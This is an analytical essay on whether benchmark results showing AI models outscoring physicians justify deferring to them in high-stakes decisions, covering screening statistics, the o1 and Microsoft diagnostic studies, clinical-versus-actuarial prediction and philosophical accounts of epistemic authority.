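# When a Model Outscores Experts: Benchmark Accuracy as a Reason for Deference in High-Stakes Decisions

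## The question and the measures it depends on

Doctors, lenders and other professionals now work alongside statistical models that make the same judgements they do, such as whether a scan shows cancer or whether an applicant will repay a loan. On some tests the models make fewer mistakes. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with o1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported that in early emergency-room cases the model reached the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, 67% of the time, and the physicians about 50% to 55%. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as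 general physicians in a controlled simulation. The practical question is when a score like this gives someone good reason to follow the model in decisions where a mistake can end a life or take away a livelihood.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on several thousand old mammograms, and the model makes fewer errors than the hospital's radiologists. Later, a radiologist sees nothing wrong in a new patient's mammogram, but the model flags it. Someone must decide whether to call the patient back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

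The test result is some reason to side with the model. Cases where the model and the radiologist agree affect both scores equally, so a model with the higher score must have been right in more than half of the disagreements. But it may still have been wrong in most of the disagreements where it alone raised the alarm. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the test produced 100 disagreements. In 70 of them, the radiologist raised the alarm and the model cleared the patient, and the model was right 65 times. In the other 30, only the model raised the alarm, and it was right 5 times. The model was right in 70 of the 100 disagreements, but 25 of the 30 alarms it raised alone were false.

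Real disagreements are somewhat like this. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres, where two people read every mammogram, and replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. Pairs of human readers then ruled on the disputed cases, and at one centre on the undisputed recalls as well. The pairs overruled correct alarms from the AI for 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it by the next screening round. But they also spared many women a needless recall. Recalling everyone flagged by either the first reader or the AI would have brought back 11.8% of the healthy women, and the pairs' rulings reduced this to 3.2%.

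### Four arrangements that share a name

Deferring to a model means adopting its verdict in place of one's own judgement, or letting it decide without a human reading the case. People use the word for at least four arrangements, and a score that is good enough for one may be far from good enough for another.

The mildest is advice, where the doctor sees the model's output, weighs it and decides. The model's accuracy still matters here, because advice affects decisions even when the doctor can ignore it and nobody has agreed to defer. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, who had all just taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases with an AI to consult. Half of them received accurate suggestions throughout, while the other half received suggestions with errors that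 the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. The physicians with accurate advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The trial was small, and because everyone took the course, it cannot show how much the training helped.

A model can also break the tie when two experts disagree. Two papers on breast screening describe a similar arrangement with the roles reversed, in which the model can reopen a case but people decide the outcome. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and the cases to which the software gives its highest risk score go to a consensus meeting of the two readers and a programme director. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, if the human readers clear a woman but the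 AI does not, two or three senior readers look again, with the AI's suspicious regions marked on the image.

In the third arrangement, the model's verdict is the default and a person may override it. Unlike advice, a default takes effect if the person does nothing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) includes this level in its scale of oversight as "human on the loop", where the action proceeds unless the human vetoes it.

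In the last arrangement, the model decides alone. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts medical systems into assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous, and places no current system fully in the autonomous class. Press reports can make a system sound more autonomous than it is. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described a Utah pilot run by the company Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions, as an AI prescribing medication with "no doctor required". About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The plan was to relax this requirement in stages, with real-time physician review for the first 250 patients and review after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous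 AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

A second Utah pilot, which the state approved in October 2026, goes further by covering new prescriptions, for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it also has three stages of physician review. Under the Doctronic plan, one product would go from roughly advising to deciding almost alone after its first 250 patients, even though the model might not change. Existing terms offer little help in tracking such shifts. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) points out that medicine has no standard levels of AI autonomy, whereas aviation has defined levels of automation.

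Two complications apply to all four arrangements. A model may decline to answer some cases (abstention), leaving them to people. Philosophers also disagree about preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons altogether.

### What the scores measure

The usual headline figure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on cases kept out of the model's training data. Developers hold cases back because a flexible model can fit the quirks of its training cases and then do badly on new ones. The held-out cases may still come from the same hospital and years as the training data. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call such a test internal validation and reserve "external" for tests on patients from another place, period or setting.

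Accuracy combines two kinds of success. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Both group cases by the patient's true condition, which nobody knows when the model gives its output. A doctor looking at a flagged patient therefore needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are diseased. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are healthy. The same measures apply to lending, with "will not repay" in place of "diseased".

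All of these figures need an answer key. In medicine it is called the reference standard, and it is whatever the testers treat as the right answer, such as a biopsy result or a panel's opinion. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of rules for reporting diagnostic studies, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that is free of error. Because an error-free method is rarely available, a study usually measures how well the test agrees with the reference standard. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains that this is a weaker result than measuring how well the test detects the disease.

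The choice of answer key can matter more than the choice between human and machine. In the London study, sensitivity for cancers that the original screening had found was 92.3% in the pathway with the AI and 92.6% in the all-human pathway. When Warren and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next round, over 39 months, the figures fell to 49.2% and 48.0%. The differences between the pathways were too small to mean much on either key. The narrower key also favours the original readers, because it includes a cancer only if at least one of them had recalled the woman. Their sensitivity on it before any arbitration was therefore exactly 100%.

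Many models produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. ADNEX, for example, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2024 overview, apply it to 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. With the threshold at 10%, ADNEX flags 578 women, including 414 of those with a malignant tumour, which gives a sensitivity of 95%. Its specificity is only 64%. Raising the threshold would increase specificity but reduce sensitivity.

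The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots that trade-off, with sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

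Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, when a well-calibrated model gives heart-surgery patients a 10% risk of death, about 10% of them die. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that were tested on 2 million patients and had almost the same AUC, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. NICE Framingham overstated the risk despite its slightly higher AUC, and doctors who followed it would have treated almost twice as many men.

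### One model in two populations

The same model's score means different things depending on the disease's prevalence, or how common it is. In an example with invented numbers, a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its developers test it on a set in which half the people have the disease. Researchers often enrich test sets this way because, at the natural rate, they would need a huge number of scans to collect enough cases. A clinic then uses the model for screening, where 0.6% of people have the disease.

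| Per 100,000 people (invented numbers) | Half have the disease | 0.6% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 50,000 | 600 |
| True alarms | 45,000 | 540 |
| Missed cases | 5,000 | 60 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,940 |
| Healthy people cleared | 45,000 | 89,460 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 90% | 5.2% |
| Accuracy of always saying "healthy" | 50% | 99.4% |

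The general formula, with all quantities as fractions, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When the disease is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because a 10% error rate among the many healthy people produces far more false alarms than there are sick people. Accuracy doesn't reflect this, since it is 90% in both columns. For the rare disease, a rule that declares everyone healthy would even be more than nine points more accurate than the model, despite finding no cases.

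These invented numbers are close to those of ordinary screening by humans. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) covers 1,843,591 digital mammograms from American practice between 2011 and 2018. Cancer followed within a year in 11,212 cases, or 0.61%. The radiologists' sensitivity was 87.6%, their specificity was 90.2%, and 5.2% of their positive readings were correct. Those counts imply an accuracy of 90.2%, while calling every mammogram healthy would have been 99.4% accurate. That rule's higher accuracy is no reason to replace the radiologists, who found 9,822 cancers that it would have missed.

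A low predictive value does not necessarily mean that a person or model performs badly. In the invented example, an alarm raises the chance of disease from 0.6% to about 5%, and an all-clear lowers it to below 0.1%. A 5% chance of cancer is high enough to justify taking more images but far too low to justify removing a breast. Whether to defer to the alarm depends on what would be done in response, which accuracy does not measure.

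Accuracy can fall even when a model's probabilities improve. The 894 women had 23% more cancers than ADNEX's probabilities implied. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose, but specificity and accuracy fell.

### Three gaps between a score and a reason to defer

The table above holds sensitivity and specificity constant as prevalence changes, but in practice both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had, as Bossuyt and colleagues stress. The cases a model is used on can therefore differ from the test cases in ways that no formula corrects. Calibration also tends to worsen in new settings. In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck, where 44% did, the model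 generally overestimated risk, even though the higher prevalence might suggest the opposite.

The harms of different errors are also almost never equal. Using a 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each woman who needs one. At 40%, the limit is three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones. When asked for a reasonable threshold, clinicians from different countries gave answers from 5% to 40%. They disagreed about values, which a higher AUC would not resolve. Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that good discrimination and calibration alone cannot justify using a model to guide surgery.

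The remaining gap concerns reasoning that the user cannot check. The readers in the London study could see which regions the AI had marked as suspicious, but the marks did not explain why. In the 93 women whose correct alarms they overruled, the readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment 87% of the time. Their dissatisfaction was often justified. Warren and colleagues knew the true position of the cancer in 84 of these women, and the AI had not located it correctly in 36 of them. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the readers still voted against recall.

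## How models are shown to beat experts, and what the comparisons leave out

Most claims that a model diagnoses better than doctors come from studies in which the model and some physicians get the same written cases and someone marks their answers. *Science* published two such studies in 2026, one by Brodeur and colleagues in April and one from Microsoft in October. They are among the stronger studies of language models in medicine, because most earlier ones had no physicians for comparison. But the size of each model's lead may depend on the choice of physicians, cases and marking scheme.

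### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models

The experiment closest to practice, by Brodeur and colleagues, used real records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers cut each record off at three points: the nurse's triage on arrival, the emergency physician's examination, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, two OpenAI models, o1 and the earlier GPT-4o, and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) each wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the illness, with at most five entries.

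Two other attending physicians marked the lists without knowing the source, and passed a list if it contained the right diagnosis or a very close one. According to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), software had first reduced every answer to a bare list of disease names and spelled out the abbreviations. When the markers had to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%.

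| Share of lists that passed (76 patients) | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, these percentages come to 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, o1 led the better physician by only two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two points. OpenAI has since replaced o1, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well.

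The other five experiments used written cases and mainly o1-preview, an early version of the model. The largest used 143 clinicopathological conferences, difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes for teaching. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of them. On 101 of these cases, o1-preview did better than physicians had in an earlier study.

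The widest gap came in a test of management, or deciding what to do next for the patient. The model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with their usual reference sources. The test had only five cases, for which 46 doctors gave 197 completed answers. Including more doctors makes the human average more precise, but it can't show how the model would do on other cases.

Two of the results were weaker. On six older diagnostic cases, the model's median score was 97% and that of physicians using conventional resources was 74%, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The second result concerned "cannot-miss" diagnoses, conditions too dangerous to overlook, which physicians had listed in advance for 18 teaching cases. From the triage information alone, o1-preview named a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than attending physicians, doctors in training or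 the older GPT-4. Eighteen cases are too few to show that the model and the doctors were equally good at this, but the model's clear lead in average accuracy did not come with a clear lead in avoiding the most harmful errors.

In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The *Science* paper does not have "superhuman" in its title, and it lists the cannot-miss diagnoses and the six older cases among its limitations. The emergency results hardly changed between the two versions. In the preprint, o1 scored 65.8% at triage and the physicians scored 54.4% and 48.1%, on 79 patients.

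### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

A published case gives the reader all the relevant findings at once, whereas a doctor has to find them. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tried to include that search by turning 304 NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 into a game called SDBench. A human or machine player starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a single diagnosis.

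Two language models run the game. The Gatekeeper has the whole case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. The Judge scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A four or five counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

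Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors in turn, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to needless expense. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, a version that took costs into account got 79.9% of cases right, and a version that pooled the answers of several panels got 85.5%. The claim of a fourfold advantage comes from comparing these scores with the 19.9% average of 21 physicians from the United States and Britain.

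The simulated panel explains little of that gap. With a simple prompt and no panel, o3 reached 78.6%. The standard panel raised this to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain, but it cut the estimated cost of testing from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, also attributes most of the performance in the later results to the underlying models.

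By the time the study appeared in *Science*, the advantage had shrunk to "more than twice as accurate", according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the system's new score as 83% and physicians' scores as 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and online references. The system's score is 3.8 times the first physician score, which is close to the old ratio, and 2.3 times the second. So nearly all of the change comes from comparing the system with doctors who could look things up, rather than from a drop in the system's score.

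In the preprint, Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or online medical sources. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that this took away textbooks, colleagues and other resources on which medical practice depends. Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the NEJM cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Both points are fair, and reporting the physicians' results with and without reference material is a good way to address them. Reference material raised the physicians' scores by 14 percentage points, about twice what the most elaborate simulated panel had added to o3's.

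Microsoft used a bolder label than Brodeur and colleagues, announcing the October results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

### Which physicians the model has to beat

Even with textbooks, the physicians in Microsoft's study faced cases that few of them would handle alone. The preprint's 21 physicians were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, but the cases came from all over medicine. In practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range, and ask whether the fair comparison is with a hospital's whole team. The *Science* study still compared the system with individuals. Working conditions may also have affected the results. The physicians in the preprint were free to take their time but were also told to complete as many cases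 as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right.

The choice of cases also affects how impressive a ratio sounds. The journal version added a set of more typical emergency cases, on which EconoTimes reports 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians, a ratio of 1.7. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a model can be twice as accurate as physicians only on cases they get right at most half the time, and four times as accurate only on cases they get right at most a quarter of the time. For a hospital deciding whether to follow a model, the gap in percentage points on its usual mix of patients is more useful than the ratio.

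The Boston study has a different problem with its comparison group. The two physicians compared with the model were specialists in internal medicine, although the title of The Public's Radio's *in real world test an ai model did better than er doctors* will lead many readers to think they were emergency doctors. They worked from the record, without meeting the patients. The emergency doctors who had treated these patients contributed only through their notes in the file.

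The comparison included only two internists. Their scores differed by about nine percentage points both after the emergency physician's examination and at admission. At admission, o1 led one by 12 points and the other by 3. A different pair could easily have made the model's lead look much larger or much smaller, and we can't tell from a sample of two where the typical internist would fall.

In several of the written tests, the human scores came from earlier studies, so the markers graded only the model's new answers. The management test, where the model's lead was largest, was one of these, and it therefore lacked the blinding that makes the emergency experiment convincing.

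### Hard cases, admitted patients and the answer key

NEJM picks its cases because they are difficult and instructive. Every patient in them is ill, usually with an uncommon condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that SDBench includes no healthy patients or benign complaints, so they could not measure how often the system raises false alarms. A tendency to suspect rare diseases would raise a system's score on this benchmark, but in an ordinary clinic, where few people have them, it would send many patients for needless tests.

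The Boston sample is better in this respect, because the team drew patients at random from a two-week period. According to the preprint, though, they drew only from patients whom the hospital later admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. The sample leaves out everyone the department sent home. That group would include most people with minor complaints, on whom a model could raise false alarms, and anyone whose serious illness the doctors missed.

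The reference standard for the 304 NEJM cases is the published diagnosis. For the emergency patients, according to the preprint, two physicians each read the entire record, including follow-up visits, noted a final diagnosis, and settled their differences in person. The same two physicians later marked the lists without knowing which were the model's, so this arrangement does not obviously favour either side. But their diagnoses can only be as good as the record. If nobody ordered the test that would have revealed a disease, the reference diagnosis omits it, and a model or doctor that listed it gets no credit.

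Marking also involved judgement. Before discussion, the two markers agreed on only 54% of the 911 lists they scored. At triage, o1 led the better physician by nine patients, and some of those nine may depend on what counts as "very close". The blinding makes it unlikely that the markers' leanings produced the lead, but it doesn't make the size of the lead more certain.

The marking in SDBench could also be biased, because the Judge runs on o3, the same model that MAI-DxO uses to make its diagnoses, and a model might give higher marks to answers phrased the way it would phrase them. To check this, Nori and colleagues had physicians at the company mark 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. The physicians disagreed with the Judge in five cases, and in four of those they thought its marking was too strict. With so few disagreements, lenient marking cannot explain a gap of 60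 points. The evidence on the Gatekeeper's invented test results is less reassuring. Reviewers found that none of the 508 responses they checked, real and invented, gave away the diagnosis, but an invented result is still a language model's prediction of what the test would have shown.

### What a long list can earn

The main rubric in the Boston study, the Bond score, runs from zero to five. A list of diagnoses gets five points if the exact diagnosis appears anywhere in it, and wrong entries don't lower the score. In one case from the preprint, a patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model ranked cutaneous anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and the correct infection third out of seven. The markers gave it full marks, even though a doctor who adopted its first answer would have had the wrong diagnosis.

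On the 143 NEJM cases, o1-preview's score depends heavily on what counts as correct. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases but ranked it first in only 52%. Counting near misses and merely helpful suggestions raises the 78.3% to 97.9%. A list with the right answer in third place is useful as a reminder of possibilities, but if the model's verdict is to replace the doctor's, the 52% is more relevant.

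A model can outscore doctors just by listing more diagnoses. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely diseases. A doctor who lists the two worth testing for first will include the right one 20% of the time. A model that lists five will include it 50% of the time, even if it is no better at telling the diseases apart. The emergency experiment's limit of five entries reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, because participants could still list fewer. SDBench avoids the problem by accepting only one final diagnosis.

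The experiment on written reasoning raises a similar doubt. It used 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, and a ten-point scale for how well an answer documented the thinking behind it. The model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, and attending physicians on 28 of 80. Some of this gap may reflect writing habits more than clinical reasoning, because language models write long justifications whenever prompted, while busy doctors tend to write briefly.

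### Cases that may be in the training data

If a published case was in a model's training data, the model may answer it partly from memory. Brodeur and colleagues tested for this by comparing o1-preview's accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ended. Accuracy was 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

That is limited reassurance, because there were so few newer cases. The percentages fit 87 correct answers out of 109 older cases and 25 out of 34 newer ones, which gives a rough 95% interval for the change in accuracy from a gain of 10 percentage points to a loss of 23. The data are compatible with anything from no memorisation to quite a lot. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thinks the check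 makes contamination unlikely but doesn't rule it out. He thinks only a prospective study, on patients who fall ill after the model is finished, could rule it out.

Two of Brodeur and colleagues' other experiments provide better evidence. One used the six older diagnostic cases, which had never been made public so that nobody could memorise them, and the model scored 97%. The other used private hospital emergency records, so memorisation can't plausibly explain the model's lead at triage. This is one more reason to give the emergency experiment more weight than the NEJM results.

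Microsoft's researchers kept the 56 most recent cases hidden from their own developers until the design of MAI-DxO was final. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on them than on the full set of 304, whereas memorisation would have made them do worse. The physicians were tested only on these 56, so their comparison with the AI systems does not depend on the older cases. However, such a test set is useful only for a short time, because a model trained in 2026 may well have had the 2024 and 2025 cases in its training data.

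Testers can also check a multiple-choice exam by altering its questions and seeing how the model's score changes. If they replace the correct option with "none of the above", a model that works from the patient's symptoms should still do well, but one that has learned to recognise the familiar answer will pick a wrong option. If they delete the scan from a question about a scan and the model still answers correctly, the question wasn't testing its ability to read scans. These checks examine construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. SDBench has no answer options, so the nearest equivalent would be to change a few findings in a published case until a different diagnosis fits, and then see whether the model's answer changes.

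### Working from text alone

In both studies, doctors and models worked from text. This may disadvantage the doctors more, because they are used to seeing how ill a patient looks and hearing how the patient breathes. Brodeur and colleagues stress this limitation and cite studies suggesting that language models reason less well about images and sounds.

Clinicians also wrote the text in the Boston records. The triage entry already included a presumptive diagnosis and the nurse's note. By admission, the file also held the doctors' notes on their examination, their assessment and their plan. Some of o1's improvement from 67.1% to 81.6% may therefore come from reading what the treating doctors had concluded. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since the internists had the same notes. But the scores measure how the model performs with good notes from experienced staff, not how it would perform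 if patients typed in their own symptoms.

The study also tested a narrow task. Carneiro called the press release's reference to emergency room decisions too optimistic, since the study tested second opinions on a diagnosis and no one acted on them. Brodeur and colleagues make the related point that decisions in an emergency department are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and a better list of diagnoses may change none of these.

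Wei Xing, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, pointed out that the emergency results don't include an analysis of which patients the model got wrong. The errors might be scattered or concentrated among elderly patients or people who speak little English. The model's 25 failures at triage are unlikely to be enough to tell. But a doctor treating a particular patient needs to know, because the model could average 67.1% and still be less accurate than the physicians for some group of patients.

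Microsoft's next study should deal with some of these gaps. EconoTimes reports that patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will interact with MAI-DxO directly while physicians assess them independently. As of late October 2026, the company had not given a start date.

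## The argument from a better track record to deference

A doctor could accept all the scores reported for o1 and MAI-DxO and still ask why a model's average should settle the diagnosis of one particular patient. The usual answer is an argument from track record, which goes roughly like this:

1. On the test cases, the model was right more often than the doctor.
2. The present case is of the same kind as the test cases.
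3. The doctor knows nothing about the present case that would show who is right if the two disagree.
4. Therefore, if they disagree, the model is more likely to be right.
5. Either mistake would do equal harm, so the doctor should act on the diagnosis that is more likely to be right.
6. Therefore, the doctor should adopt the model's diagnosis.

The argument assumes that the case at hand is similar to the benchmark cases and that errors are equally harmful. Real cases often violate these assumptions. Even when both hold, doctors usually have their own reasons for the diagnosis they prefer, and philosophers disagree about how doctors should treat those reasons when a more accurate source contradicts that diagnosis.

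### Formulas against clinicians

The evidence for the argument is much older than language models. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would offend again after release. As Recht (2025) describes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

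Burgess also compared the formula with two prison psychiatrists. When the formula predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. For predicted violations, the formula was right 51% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula made a prediction for every man, so the comparison probably favors the psychiatrists.

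In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl discussed a dozen more such studies and found that statistical rules were seldom worse than clinicians and often much better. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case in *Science* in 1989. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the best-known summary of the evidence, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

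Meehl gave a more one-sided summary of the same studies. In a 1996 preface, included in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he put the share that favoured clinicians at no more than 5%. Clinicians rarely won on either count, but in more than half of the studies the formula had no substantial lead either. The results therefore support a presumption in favour of formulas more than they support expecting a large gain from any one of them.

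Recht gives a mathematical reason for the pattern. Suppose that the formula and the clinician have to work from the same recorded data, and that someone then scores them on their average over many cases. Take all the people with identical records, and let q be the fraction of them who have the outcome, such as reoffending. Let S(p, 1) be the score for making prediction p when the outcome happens, and S(p, 0) the score when it doesn't. Anyone who makes prediction p for the whole group gets an average score of:

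q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best prediction therefore depends only on q and the scoring rule. If the score counts correct answers, the best prediction is the more common outcome in the group.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them will recover. Predicting recovery for everyone would be correct 70 times. A clinician who uses only the records and predicts that 20 of the patients won't recover can expect to be right about 6 of those 20 and 56 of the other 80, or 62 in all.

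This result applies to the best possible rule. An actual formula has to estimate q from past cases, and it can do worse than a good clinician if those cases are too few or the patients in them differ from today's. Meehl also limited the claim to questions with a few possible answers, and thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended ones.

Many people object that each patient is unique. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because full knowledge of that person's life would make the answer certain. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the medical version of this objection in 1952 by arguing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's past patients are no guide to treatment either. Allport was right that more knowledge could change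 the number, but without that knowledge, 80% is the best estimate available.

### The broken leg

The assumption that the clinician has no information beyond what the model uses is sometimes false. In Meehl's example, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will lower the estimate to nearly zero, while the table will still give 90% because it has no column for broken legs.

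Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things, but wouldn't take their word that they had. If a clinician claims that a case is different, or that "this time I'm surer", Meehl proposed counting how often the clinician has been right when making such claims. If that rate is still below the table's, "we would be well advised to ignore him".

A broken leg is an unusually easy exception, because anyone can see it and nobody doubts that it will stop someone from going to the cinema. A doctor's impression that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests may also contain information that the model lacks, but it is much harder to tell how much. Researchers have since used experiments and loan officers' records to test how well people choose when to override a model.

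There are also fewer facts that only the clinician can use than there were in 1954. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. A model with Glotz's medical notes would probably take the broken leg into account if the notes mentioned it.

### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski is the best-known defender of preemption on questions of belief, which means replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces her theory to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for acting.

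*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out how a better track record is supposed to support deference. If an authority reliably does better than you, your most accurate policy is to believe whatever it tells you. Any compromise, such as averaging its verdict with your own evidence, will sometimes lead you away from the better answer. The clinician who picked 20 exceptions and dropped from 70 correct predictions to 62 made this mistake.

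Other philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, prefer a total evidence view, in which the authority's verdict carries a lot of weight but one's own reasons still count. They object to preemption partly because an authority may have overlooked something that the other person knows. Lackey adds that people who have set their own reasons aside may be unable to recognise a bad authority, because those reasons might have exposed it. Jäger and Dormandy worry about people who give up the grounds for their old belief without getting new ones. A doctor who adopts a diagnosis in this way has little to reason from when the patient's condition changes.

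Lange thinks all of these problems are worse with AI, partly because many models give no reasons and show no hesitation, and partly because their good average results can make them seem infallible. Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view for AI. Users withhold or revisit deference if any of four conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the AI was validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
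- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. The first condition covers the assumption that the new case resembles the test cases, and the last covers the broken-leg case.

In practice, this rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Lange defines the AI's output as a reason to add to one's own, but the rule has no step for combining the two. If none of the four conditions holds, a radiologist who is less accurate than the model on average and has only the same scan to go on must defer to the model, however clear the scan looks. Lange also expects the rule to protect doctors' skills because they must stay alert for exceptions, but that seems optimistic if they would normally adopt the model's answer.

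### Can a model be an authority?

Both views come from debates about human authorities, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can be one. Rico Hauswald is the main defender of "artificial epistemic authorities". As Lange describes Hauswald's account, an authority must be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, but it need not have beliefs or intend to communicate. Mizrahi (2025) replies in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable.

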